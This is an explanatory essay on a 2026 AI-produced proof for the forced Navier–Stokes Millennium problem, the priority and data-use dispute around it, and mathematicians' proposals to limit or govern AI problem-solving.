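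The official formulation of the problem has always included the force, according to *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026). Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* explains that most experts leave the force out when they write down the problem, because they had assumed that it made no difference. The problem is therefore solved as Clay set it. Some might still say that the solution used a loophole, but that objection is about how much mathematicians learn from the answer.

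### Forced blowup before September

Diego Córdoba of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa had the idea of attacking the problem through the force. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes their approach as unusual. In 2013 Thomas Hou and Guo Luo had used computer models to find a blowup of the Euler equations inside a cylinder, and similar techniques then came to dominate the subject. In his 2021 dissertation, Martínez-Zoroa used no computers. By 2023 he and Córdoba had proved that a version of the Euler equations with a rough force blows up.

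Their method builds a flow in layers, each adding finer ripples than the last. Tao explains that the broad, slowly varying part of the flow amplifies the fine ripples exponentially until they dominate the flow and the next layer can begin. The ripples hardly disturb the broad part, which makes the process easier to control.

Each layer needs only a smooth force, but infinitely many smooth forces can add up to a rough one. The same happens with the sum of the waves 2⁻ⁿ sin(4ⁿx) for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The waves shrink fast enough for the sum to be finite everywhere, but the slope of the nth wave reaches 2ⁿ, and the sum is so jagged that it has no slope at any point. Clay's problem requires a smooth force, so Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's results did not solve it.

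Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, overcame this obstacle for several fluid equations. They worked on it as a personal project, without their employers' involvement. They used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and made slow progress for most of a year. On 15 August 2026 they obtained blowup with a smooth force for the three-dimensional Euler equations, and a week later they had checked the proof in Lean. Buckmaster called the first AI-written version that Alpöge sent him the most horrendous proof he had ever read. The two then began rewriting it so that other mathematicians could follow it, and would have liked several more weeks to do so.

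Buckmaster credited Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the basic idea and wrote that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal. In *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, Tao (2026) also presented the new results as building on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work.

### From a rumour to a proof in a week

On 1 September, OpenAI heard a rumour that somebody had resolved two Millennium problems. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the rumour and the strength of a new internal model led the company to try the model on every open Millennium problem and a few others.

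The rumour was mostly wrong. Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI tried to trace it and found that none of the OpenAI employees spreading it could name a source outside their company. He later learned that the original rumour was that Claude had proved the Navier–Stokes problem and another Millennium problem, the Hodge conjecture, "true". Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved neither, and their Euler result pointed towards blowup, the opposite of the rumoured answer to Navier–Stokes.

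On 3 September Buckmaster wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI that the rumour was probably about him and that Anthropic was not behind the work. Tao posted his warning the same day and called both the Euler and Navier–Stokes problems open. By then Buckmaster and Alpöge had held a checked proof for Euler with a smooth force for 12 days, and OpenAI's agents had been running for at least one day.

OpenAI had given the four official statements to separate groups of agents, which could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. It also set some easier problems, and on one of these, nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours and proved that the Euler equations can blow up without an outside force. The company then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. It used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on,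 and switched to a further-trained version of the model when one became available. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the first launch, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had a proof. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean and check it.

The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens (pieces of words) on Navier–Stokes and 300 billion on all the problems together. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, put the computing cost at several million dollars. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices.

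Buckmaster and Alpöge released their results just before midnight on 7 September because they had learned that OpenAI knew of their progress. Buckmaster apologised for the Euler paper, which he called "AI slop". OpenAI made its announcement about 12 hours later. It acknowledged the pair's priority on the forced Euler equations and said it did not intend to claim the Clay prize.

The first version of OpenAI's paper did not cite Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. The mathematician Emily Riehl noticed that the company had later added them. Riehl (2026) used an internet archive to date the new version, which is a page longer, to the evening of 8 September.

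### The drafts in Codex

Buckmaster and Alpöge had put all their project's drafts into Codex, an OpenAI product. In calls with OpenAI on 6 September, Buckmaster learned that the company had a Navier–Stokes proof that used a smooth force. This alarmed him, because he and Alpöge had quietly chosen that route and he knew of almost nobody else working on it. He asked whether the model had been trained on their Codex sessions or had access to them. By his account, OpenAI's staff replied that the model had not looked up user data, and did not answer when he asked again about training. He also wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used his data and that he was not accusing anyone.

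Buckmaster also reports that Bubeck wanted Alpöge left off any joint paper because Alpöge worked for a competitor. Bubeck called the allegations about him false and inflammatory.

On 8 September OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen any of the pair's work before its release, and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It added that the proofs differ significantly and that the two Euler results are different theorems, since only one involves a force. But it said it could not rule out the unlikely possibility that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models.

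Such an influence was at least possible. Popular AI reports that OpenAI may train on what people type into personal Codex accounts unless they opt out, but excludes business accounts by default. The internal model had been in training since 28 August, and Buckmaster pointed out that he and Alpöge had found their result before then. An anonymous Belgian researcher notes in *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026) that a de-identified conversation can still contain an original strategy or a whole sequence of lemmas.

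Comparing the proofs has not settled the matter. Howlett (2026), in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, reports that Bubeck emphatically denied that the pair's work had influenced OpenAI. Bubeck said that the model had solved the Euler problem by totally different means, but the Navier–Stokes proof does use a method similar to the pair's. After a first look, Alpöge thought that the Navier–Stokes proof was closer to another Euler proof that he and Buckmaster had not published. If he is right, the dispute depends less on the resemblance to their published paper and more on what was in their Codex sessions.

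### What the proof shows about OpenAI's system

The Lean check shows that the proof is correct, but the proof's value as evidence of the system's ability depends on where the method came from. The Belgian researcher distinguishes three possibilities: OpenAI's system used the confidential drafts, OpenAI learned indirectly that a particular strategy was promising, or the system found a similar method independently.

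The rumour that OpenAI admits to hearing contained very little mathematics. One version had the answer backwards, and OpenAI's agents tried both answers anyway. But the rumour gave the company a reason to spend millions of dollars on these problems that week. It therefore does not weaken the evidence that the system can prove such a theorem, though OpenAI might not have made the attempt without Buckmaster and Alpöge. Willison compares this with computer security, where the rumour of a flaw alone can now be enough for others to find it with AI agents.

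A hint that the force was the promising part of the problem would have helped OpenAI much more, because it could then have concentrated its agents there. The drafts would have helped even more, although they did not contain the answer. Buckmaster and Alpöge had a proof for Euler and believed they had one, not yet checked, for a version of Navier–Stokes with weakened viscosity. Quanta Magazine notes that even the slightest friction changes a fluid's behaviour profoundly. If OpenAI's system did have the drafts, which is the least favourable assumption, it took a new method and extended it to a considerably harder case. That would still be impressive, but it would be little evidence of whether the system could have found the method itself.

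The system also had a legitimate source for the method. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their papers, the agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and the official problem mentions the force. How suspicious the similarity looks therefore depends on how often a system with only these public sources would choose the same route. Suppose an observer starts with a 5% belief that the drafts shaped the model, and thinks that a model shaped by them would take this route 90% of the time. (All the figures here are invented.) If an uninfluenced model would take it half the time, the belief rises only to about 9%:

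(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.5) ≈ 0.09.

If an uninfluenced model would take this direction only 5% of the time, the belief rises to 49%. Buckmaster thinks nobody arrives at this direction in a few days from the problem statement, which supports the lower rate. The higher rate is supported by the size of OpenAI's search, since thousands of agents can try many unpopular routes.

OpenAI offered to show Buckmaster all of its prompts. These would reveal what its staff told the agents, but not what the model had learned in training. Checking that would require searching for the pair's ideas, as well as their exact words, in the training data of every version of the model that OpenAI used.

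### Why good problems are scarce

On 8 September, a few hours after OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) defended his warning by explaining how AI systems could use up valuable problems even though people can ask infinitely many mathematical questions. He compared this to a country running short of drinking water while surrounded by ocean. Anyone can create an open problem by asking for an absurdly distant digit of π, but the answer would not lead to further mathematics. Most possible problems have no particular connection to other questions, or are too easy or too hard for known techniques, so people learn nothing from attempting them.

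Tao had also compared open problems from before the AI era to steel made before the first nuclear explosions. Physicists value this steel for sensitive instruments because later steel contains traces of fallout, and nobody can make more of the older steel.

Tao also argues that mathematicians recognise a good problem largely by their sense of what is difficult. A student might try ten related questions and solve the four that a standard technique can handle. The other six show where the technique stops working, and the easiest of them is probably a good thesis topic. If an automated solver, meaning an AI system that searches for proofs with little human direction, answers all ten overnight, the student has ten correct answers but does not know which question deserved attention. Tao describes this as flattening the landscape of difficulty. Benchmark saturation is similar, except that it makes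 the systems, rather than the questions, impossible to tell apart.

The limits of AI systems could in principle provide a new boundary, and people could look for topics among the problems that are still too hard for these systems. Tao answers that nobody can see where this boundary is, because the technology changes quickly and AI companies do not disclose their failures or how they reached their successes. The lack of data on failures also makes a system's success rate hard to estimate.

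He argued that in these conditions the scarce resource is knowing which problems are promising, and that even a rumour that someone is working on one can attract a massive AI effort. People may respond by keeping their best problems to themselves.

Cost limits this to some extent, since no company will spend several million dollars on every open question. But the smaller problems that train students are much cheaper to solve. In First Proof's third batch, GPT-6 Astra proved seven of ten research lemmas for $36. If Tao is right about flattening, it may affect problems of that size before it affects the famous ones.

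Tao's argument also assumes that people find good new problems more slowly than AI systems solve the old ones. That is plausible, but he gives no figures for either rate.

### The declaration of the Fields medallists

On 11 September, 25 Fields Medalists, including Tao, published a joint declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (in Tao, 2026). They wrote that AI companies' push to solve mathematical problems as a benchmark harms mathematics, and that the companies' goals are "severely misaligned" with those of mathematicians.

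Their central argument is that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding. A famous problem used to be a good measure of progress because nobody could solve it without new insight. Other mathematicians then spent years studying, simplifying and discussing the solution, until it could go into a textbook. An AI system can produce the solution without the rest of this process, so a solved problem no longer guarantees that anyone understands more than before. Similarly, when teachers prepare pupils for one particular exam, marks can rise faster than knowledge.

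The signatories also describe how supervisors choose problems to develop a student's skills. A student who reads the answer gets less from such a problem, even if the published solution is clear and full of new ideas, because the training comes from working on the problem.

They also complain that companies often announce solutions before anybody has isolated the new ideas or cited earlier work properly, which raises questions of plagiarism. This had already happened in August, when OpenAI presented ten results from Astra. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said that one of them, on sphere packing, relied on his 2016 paper. OpenAI promised updates in line with academic practice.

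Companies could deal with these complaints quite easily. OpenAI added the missing citations to its Navier–Stokes paper within a day, and it could have waited for a better explanation before announcing the result. The central complaint is that people have lost the chance to search for the proof themselves, which a more careful write-up cannot restore.

One of the signatories, Hugo Duminil-Copin, had gone further in an earlier interview, saying that AI discoveries "risk decapitating entire fields" before they have developed fully. The joint declaration warns that the mass production of true-or-false answers "could destroy fertile ground", but it accepts that AI could also deepen and speed up genuine mathematical study. It does not ask companies to stop working on any particular problem. The declaration offers no measurements and relies on the experience of 25 people who know very well how mathematics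 develops. That experience comes almost entirely from a time when machines couldn't solve problems of this kind.

### What people can still do with a published answer

The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) reports that mathematicians were divided and that some found the advances exciting. One reason for optimism is that anyone can read a published proof, however its authors found it, and this one contains ideas worth studying.

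OpenAI's *Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes* begins with several pages of physical explanation. For any flow whatever, one can define the force as whatever makes the equations hold. The challenge is to find a flow whose speed becomes infinite while that force stays smooth. The paper uses a vortex whose core shrinks into an ever thinner column. If τ is the time left before the singularity and h is a small fixed number below 1/100, the core's dimensions and speed change roughly as

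radius ∝ τ^(1/2),  height ∝ τ^(1/2 − h),  speed ∝ τ^(−1/2 − h).

Energy is proportional to volume times the square of speed, so the core's energy changes as τ^(1/2 − 3h) and falls to zero even as the speed grows without limit. If h is 0.005, cutting the remaining time by a factor of 10,000 makes the fluid about 105 times faster and leaves the core with about 1/87 of its energy. Outside the core, the vortex has to join calmer fluid, and keeping it going there would take an infinite force. The proof avoids this by adding tiny oscillating pulses, which draw energy from the vortex and carry momentum to where it is needed.

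A mathematician can learn something from this outline in an afternoon. The complete argument is 166 pages long, and Brumfiel found later in September that mathematicians were so far gaining little from it. But that report covers only the first few weeks, and the medallists themselves say that absorbing a proof is always slow.

A solution can also raise new questions. OpenAI's proof left open whether Navier–Stokes can blow up without an outside force, and work on this continued. On 20 November, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) listed several new results in order of how well people had "digested" them. The first was a human-readable proof that the Euler equations blow up without a force, which Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had written with heavy AI assistance and checked in Lean. The second was an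 unforced singularity for Navier–Stokes.

These results are evidence against the fear that OpenAI's announcement would end research on the subject. They also continue the explanatory work that the rush in September had cut short. But they don't show that anyone learned much from OpenAI's proof. Two of the three authors were already ahead of everyone else, and Buckmaster had mentioned a possible path to unforced Euler in a statement he released before OpenAI's paper. The speed of these results is also a concern, because the question OpenAI left open in September was answered in less than 11 weeks. New questions may keep arising but be answered too quickly for students to train on them.

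The answer itself also has value, because it settles a question people had wondered about for about 90 years. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that he was thrilled to see the problem solved, and Córdoba said that nobody believed ten years ago that Navier–Stokes had a singularity. Martínez-Zoroa said that it would have been nice to solve it themselves, but that he was very happy for Buckmaster. Tao does not deny that an answer has value, but he argues that the research lost by getting it can be worth more, depending on how much one thinks people would have discovered on the way.

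AI systems can help people understand mathematics as well as solve problems. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, writes that he has used AI to better understand ideas that interest him, and he considers such understanding the purpose of research. He would be thrilled if things stayed as they are now, but he worries about what comes next as the new tools upend how people do mathematics.

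Buckmaster called the events of September a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", after the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) take up the comparison and ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people have said of chess and Go. It is some comfort that people still enjoy chess, but mathematicians have used unsolved problems to train and to earn a reputation, and chess players don't need an unplayed game for either.

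OpenAI's reasons for publishing had little to do with these benefits. It said that it generally aims to help scientists advance research, but that it released this result to report on the progress of its models. Tao had objected to a similar use of a famous problem five days earlier. The company also wrote that its wider goals might require more deliberate choices about the pace of progress.

### How to measure a loss of research value

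The dispute over research value is partly factual, and some of the facts can be checked. If Tao and the other medallists are right, one would expect mathematicians to take fewer ideas from a problem solved by an AI system than from a similar one solved by people. Prime gaps offer a rough comparison, because Maynard's method and the Polymath collaboration followed within about a year of Zhang's proof. For Navier–Stokes, one could check whether later papers on other equations use the pulses and the shrinking vortex, and whether their authors can explain why these devices work.

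Another sign would be how long people take to produce a shorter proof that a specialist can present in a few lectures. Citation counts would be less useful, because AI systems can now write papers that cite one another. The number of students who start a thesis on fluid singularities would also help, especially compared with the number in neighbouring subjects where AI companies have not yet solved a famous problem.

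All these comparisons have weaknesses. Companies choose famous problems in active fields, which would probably have developed differently from neighbouring fields anyway. AI tools are also changing the neighbouring fields. Companies could reduce the first weakness by agreeing on a list of comparable open problems, attempting a randomly chosen half, and leaving the other half to people for a few years. Even then, nobody could count the methods that people would have invented for the problems the companies solved.

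The results would also arrive slowly. A doctorate usually takes four or five years, so students who chose their subject in autumn 2026 will not finish until about 2031.

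## June to December 2026: proposals to limit what AI solvers may attempt

Tao fears that AI systems will use up good problems faster than people find new ones. One proposed remedy is an off-limits list of open problems, or whole classes of them, that people would work on without automated solvers. Other proposals from the second half of 2026 would let solvers attempt any problem, but would limit which models companies may use or change the credit a solution earns.

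### Declaring problems off-limits

*Mathematicians need to act*, an essay by a doctoral student at the California Institute of Technology, calls it "unethical to ask a large language model to prove a new result" in the current climate. The student wrote it in August, on the day OpenAI announced ten results from Astra. The rule would last until mathematicians agree on firmer norms about what counts as a contribution. It comes closer to an off-limits list than the Fields medallists' September declaration, which did not ask for one, and is broader than a list because it covers every theorem that nobody has proved yet. The rule would bind only the mathematicians who accept it. The student expects OpenAI and similar companies to ignore it, so the essay also urges mathematicians to campaign for regulation.

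The harm is partly lost research value and partly unfair credit. The student describes a proof idea of their own that a colleague would need three to six months and about 70 pages to write up. Most colleagues would consider it bad taste to take a young researcher's idea this way. A model given the same idea could write the paper for about $200, so telling people about unfinished work has become risky.

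The essay would allow machines to work on a famous problem if the field, rather than a company, made the decision. In its hypothetical example, a field has spent 80 years on one conjecture, and 60% of its mathematicians want to use language models on it. They go ahead, and the student would accept this even as one of the other 40%. This is at least a procedure for drawing up a list. It doesn't specify who belongs to the field, which matters when a vote is close, and a majority could open a problem that a minority had built its careers on.

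### What such a rule would have to specify

The people who know the problems well enough to draw up the list are usually working on them, so they gain if rivals have to stay away. A vote or a learned society could dilute that interest, but everyone could still see from the finished list which problems experts value most. Anderson (2026), in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, calls a published list of open problems "a bullseye painted on your field". In September a rumour alone led OpenAI to spend several million dollars on computing, so a solver's owner who ignored the list could use it to choose which problems to attempt. A rule that covered a whole subject, such as singularities in fluids, would reveal less than a list of specific problems, but it would stop much more work.

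The rule's scope is hard to define because theorems imply one another. For example, the refutation of ETH in October also refuted the stronger SETH, so listing only SETH would not have protected it. The rule would have to cover every statement that settles a listed problem, and nobody can list them all in advance.

A permanent rule might leave some questions unanswered forever. A five-year limit would be long enough for most doctorates, but it would protect people's chance to work on a problem more than their chance to solve it first. Suppose, for illustration, that people working without automated solvers have a 4% chance each year of solving any given problem on a list of 100. After five years they would have solved about 18, since 1 − 0.96⁵ ≈ 0.18, and the solvers could then start on the other 82.

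Those 82 problems would make an excellent test because someone would have chosen them years earlier, every system could start on the same day, and failures would be easy to count. While the rule lasted, though, nobody could use them to measure AI. An off-limits list would therefore keep some tests in reserve, although its purpose is to protect research value.

The rule would also have to define what counts as an attempt. Buckmaster and Alpöge used Claude and Codex for most of a year on their fluid equations, while OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for a few days. A ban on automated solvers would presumably allow the first and forbid the second. It is less clear how it would treat a mathematician who types one prompt, waits two hours and then spends a month understanding the result. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, suggests that researchers disclose AI use by function, such as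 literature retrieval, counterexample search, proof repair, formalization or drafting. A rule could borrow these categories and permit some of them. Counterexample search would be a poor choice to permit, because finding a counterexample is enough to settle a false conjecture.

Finally, there would have to be exceptions for urgent applications. *Mathematicians need to act* takes its test from Marcel Goh, a doctoral student at McGill University. Goh considers a doctor who could use AI to diagnose twice as many patients more accurately, an office worker who could produce twice as much, and an artist who could finish a week's commission in a day. The doctor ought to use the tool, because patients would suffer otherwise. The answer is much less clear for the other two, and Goh thinks most pure mathematicians are in their position. Work on error-correcting codes for quantum computers might be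 an exception. By this standard, Navier–Stokes would have stayed on the list, since Tao doubted that an answer would change weather forecasting. But mathematicians are often wrong about which results will be useful, so somebody would need the power to take a problem off the list quickly.

### The Advisory Group's request

On 21 September, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof had now resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. The company gave no details of the new results and wanted advice on how to release them.

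OpenAI first approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board. With OpenAI's agreement, they instead formed an independent body, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its nine members include Edward Witten, Martin Hairer, Nikhil Srivastava, who helped run First Proof's second batch, and Timothy Gowers, who had publicly explained why he did not sign the medallists' declaration. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, writes that members receive no money from anyone for this work and have signed nothing that restricts what they say in public, apart from the obvious confidentiality requirements. The group will advise any AI company whose models are likely to affect mathematics significantly, but says it has no decision-making power at any of them.

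AGMAI published its first recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), on 29 September. The group first asks companies to "stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models", by which it means models that other scientists cannot use. The request limits only the choice of model, so a company could still attempt any problem, even a famous conjecture, with a model that everyone else could use too.

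The request is mainly about fairness. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a statement in which the group warned of a "two-tier system" where companies get ahead of everyone else. A company could satisfy the request by releasing its strongest model, but that might be worse for research value, because thousands of people, rather than one company, would then have a solver that can solve a subject's open problems overnight. The request would protect research value only if companies stopped testing and kept the model private for some time.

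The group's request would also affect the tests themselves. When Epoch AI ran a pre-release version of Astra on 68 Erdős problems in August, it was doing, or at least helping with, what the group now asks companies not to do. First Proof's second batch, which accepted only public models, would have been unaffected. The recommendations don't define "advanced", so it is unclear whether a company could still check an unreleased model on a ten-page lemma.

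AGMAI had asked mathematicians how companies should release results responsibly. It received over 600 replies and reports that a clear plurality supported its recommendations. Because the question was about releasing results, the replies are better evidence of support for the release rules than for the request to stop. Respondents are also likely to have stronger opinions than those who didn't reply.

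### Release rules in case companies continue

The group expected some companies to continue, so most of its document is about what they should do with the results. The group says companies should publish significant results as soon as possible. If nobody yet understands a proof, the company is responsible for making sure that people eventually do, which includes paying for some of the work. But mathematicians should lead that work, even when a company produced the proof.

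AGMAI recommends the usual preprint, peer review and talks for a paper that a mathematician fully understands and takes responsibility for. The new rules are for papers that nobody understands. Before release, the company should search the literature for related ideas and cite whoever had them first, even if its model found them independently. It should also have a model rewrite each proof in the style of an ordinary paper, with a friendly introduction and precise statements. The results should go into a scholarly repository that no AI company controls and that records later changes. As far as possible, each proof should have a version that a computer can check.

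Some of the rules would make the results much better evidence about AI. For each result, the company should name the model and publish its prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time it took and the estimated cost. It should also explain how the model came to work on that problem. If the company releases many results together, it should state how many other problems of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve. Announced successes are hard to interpret without this number, because readers can't calculate a success rate. This rule comes closest, among the proposals of these months, to addressing the use of open problems as tests.

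AGMAI recommends that existing non-profit institutions, rather than companies or AGMAI itself, distribute the money for explaining results, with the amount depending on how important and complex the results are. This funding addresses the slower part of the loss, which is that a correct answer may teach people very little if nobody has time to study it. It does not give students back the chance to find the proof themselves.

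Publishing solutions promptly spoils the problems as tests for every model trained afterwards, but delay is worse for mathematicians. From 21 September until the release, they knew that OpenAI had solved more than 100 open problems but not which ones, so anyone working on a likely candidate had to consider whether to continue.

### Refusing to cooperate

The Association for Human Mathematics puts its restrictions on mathematicians instead of companies. It announced its formation on 12 September, the day after the medallists' declaration, with the aim of protecting mathematics "from the jaws of AI companies" (Association for Human Mathematics, 2026). Anyone in mathematical research at graduate level or above can join for free.

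*Members*, from the Association for Human Mathematics, sets out two public commitments. Members agree not to provide commercial AI companies with technical labour, mathematical knowledge, consultation or publicity, and not to publish AI-generated mathematical texts, including referee reports and lecture notes. Members who accept a third, optional commitment join an "AI-free caucus" and find proofs, explore examples and pose research questions without prompting an AI tool. None of the commitments requires members to avoid a particular problem or binds anyone outside the Association.

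The list had 808 members in early October, including 532 in the caucus. By 21 October it had 1,008, including 654 in the caucus, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l’IA d’OpenAI* (2026). The caucus's share stayed at about 65%, so most people who joined the list were willing to give up AI in their own research. They are still far fewer than the 7,000-plus people who signed the medallists' declaration within a week, but signing a declaration doesn't require anyone to change how they work.

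*Mathematicians need to act* makes the strategic case for refusing, which is that AI companies depend on mathematicians to check proofs, write them up and lend the results prestige, and that mathematicians can withhold all of this. The student would also refuse free subscriptions and sponsored partnerships. The argument from dependence was stronger before computers took over much of the checking, as Astra did for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. But the companies still need people to explain what a proof means and persuade other mathematicians that it matters.

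The Association and AGMAI differ on working with AI companies. AGMAI wants companies to pay for human explanation, and its members advise OpenAI, which the Association's first commitment seems to rule out. Association members can still read a published proof and write about it independently. Speaking at a workshop that OpenAI pays for would be harder to reconcile with their promise not to provide knowledge or publicity. A member might accept money that went through an independent institution, as AGMAI recommends, though the company would still benefit from the explanation.

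### Changing what a solution is worth

In the final post of his thread of 8 September, Tao proposed that mathematicians call some problems "analysis-required". A correct answer to such a problem would earn little credit without an explanation. Anybody could still attempt the problem with any system. The label would reduce the reward for a poor attempt, but only if journals, prize committees and reporters honoured it.

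The label is meant to protect research value, since a company that wanted the credit would have to supply some of the understanding that used to come with a solution. But an unexplained answer would still be public, so the label would not preserve the problem for students or as a test of later models. It might not have changed much in September either. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper opens with several pages of physical explanation, and it is hard to say whether they would have been enough. Somebody would have to judge the quality of the explanation, since Lean can only check the proof.

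Three days before that thread, Tao had suggested that AI companies race to announce new mathematical insights instead of solutions to unsolved problems. Such a race would be difficult to judge for the same reason. Experts may take years to agree that an idea was new and worth having, whereas a company can prove that it was first with a theorem.

Guo proposes that credit for a paper exclude everything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if the author did it by hand. The author might still get credit for the choice of problem, a decisive observation, a new concept or the organisation of a theory. This would stop people from taking credit for a machine's work, but it would be hard on students. Astra proved seven of the ten research lemmas in First Proof's third batch, so a student who proved one of those seven unaided would get no credit for it, despite having learned what the exercise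 was meant to teach.

Test contamination also affects Guo's rule. An evaluator has to run a tool to find out whether it can reproduce an argument, and by then the argument may be online. A fair evaluation therefore needs the same precautions as a second solution to an open problem, including a training cutoff before the argument became public and no web access.

### The Leiden Declaration

The earliest and mildest proposal is the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, an 11-page joint statement published in June 2026, shortly after OpenAI's model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. It came out of a meeting at Leiden University in the Netherlands in autumn 2025, where about 60 researchers and policymakers discussed how technology would affect mathematics. Participants worked on the statement over the following months.

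*Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* (Sloman, 2026) reports that the declaration's main recommendations are that researchers disclose their use of AI, that all papers go through peer review, and that public funding and legal resources help universities keep up with companies. The declaration addresses researchers, journals and their funders, and assumes that mathematicians will keep using AI. Ilka Agricola, who chairs the publishing committee of the International Mathematical Union, told Sloman that AI can be extremely useful if people use it responsibly, but that a "huge mess" is crowding out the benefits.

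Part of the problem is that journal editors already receive more AI proofs than they can vet, so requiring every paper to pass peer review would either add a large burden on referees or slow publication. The declaration also raises concerns about language models repeating people's ideas without attribution, and about secrecy. Jim Portegies of Eindhoven University of Technology points out that Google DeepMind published the methods behind its AlphaProof system in a peer-reviewed journal more than a year after announcing that the system had solved three competition problems.

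By September, the Leiden declaration's tone seemed too gentle to some people. *Mathematicians need to act* calls its statements intelligent and unobjectionable but says that it does not go far enough. The Leiden group took longer and consulted more widely than the medallists, who wrote their own declaration within about a week. Tao regretted that there had been no time for the same process, but he and the other signatories had decided that the situation was too urgent.

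### OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, a week after AGMAI's request, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from its internal model. Constantin reports that they fall into 372 families of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems. Nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, and the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. Two results followed a different procedure, and one of them, about where the Riemann zeta function cannot be zero, also had a human editor.

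If each of the 372 families settles one problem, the model solved about 9% of the 4,000. Counting manuscripts instead gives 18%, but several may concern the same problem. Some papers may also contain only partial results. Even 9% is impressive for research problems given one prompt each, though the total doesn't show how hard the other 91% were. The release also spoiled several hundred problems as tests for models trained later.

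In OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company writes that it drew on AGMAI's advice. It followed the recommendations unevenly.

| AGMAI's recommendation | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on private models | Declined |
| Publish a count of failures when releasing many results | Gave a total of about 4,000 attempted problems |
| Summarise the model's reasoning for each result | Published ten summaries |
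| Supply computer-checkable proofs where possible | Supplied Lean versions of many proofs and promised more |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own page on GitHub, and is looking at community-hosted alternatives |
| Search for and cite earlier work, and write readably | Promised improvements in future releases |
| Fund human understanding through independent non-profits | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

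OpenAI refused the first recommendation, arguing that it must keep evaluating internal models on mathematics and other sciences to put the best tools in scientists' hands. It also said that it is working towards a responsible release of the model. Its argument is a fair case for some testing, since a company can hardly improve a model's mathematics without giving it problems to solve. It is less clear why the test has to use 4,000 open problems, when First Proof's organisers produce unpublished lemmas that people have already solved. OpenAI could answer that ten lemmas every few months are too few, and the organisers admit that suitable ones are scarce.

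AGMAI's members called the release "the beginning, not the completion" of the work. The Association for Human Mathematics was much harsher. In *Statements* (2026), it wrote that mathematicians had not asked for this work, rejected OpenAI's claim that it advances mathematics, and called the publication of over 700 files "a demonstration of power". It accused the company of borrowing AGMAI's legitimacy while ignoring its main request, and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

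The accusation is partly right. OpenAI's stated intention to go on testing internal models went against AGMAI's advice. Publishing the papers did not in itself go against it, since the group wanted finished results out quickly and OpenAI had announced more than 100 of them before the request. But the Association's charge of "total disregard" for scientific norms is too strong, because OpenAI disclosed its number of attempts, which few others have done. Whether the papers advance mathematics will depend on what people find in them. Constantin reports that a mathematician who had worked on Navier–Stokes doubted that all the results had been properly checked, and OpenAI accepts that some of those without a Lean version could have problems.

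Anthropic also went on working on famous problems. It says an internal Claude model found the core of its 3-SAT algorithm on 16 October, 17 days after AGMAI's request. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge announced on 20 November that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He posted four pages of text and a 17-million-line Lean proof on his website. This is close to the case AGMAI had in mind when it asked companies to pay for human understanding. AGMAI's request to stop testing would also apply if other mathematicians had no access to the Claude model he used.

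### The case against limits

In one of Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disputes that a machine's proof is a poorer source of understanding and predicts that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He argues that the idea of a valid proof has changed repeatedly, from geometric constructions to computer-assisted proofs. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which many people wrote over thousands of pages, is already more than one mathematician can fully absorb. He writes that it may take a community of mathematicians to interpret an AI system's proof, and that this is not necessarily a defect. The comparison is useful, but it leaves out how much mathematicians learned during the decades they spent on the classification. The medallists object to losing that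 period of learning.

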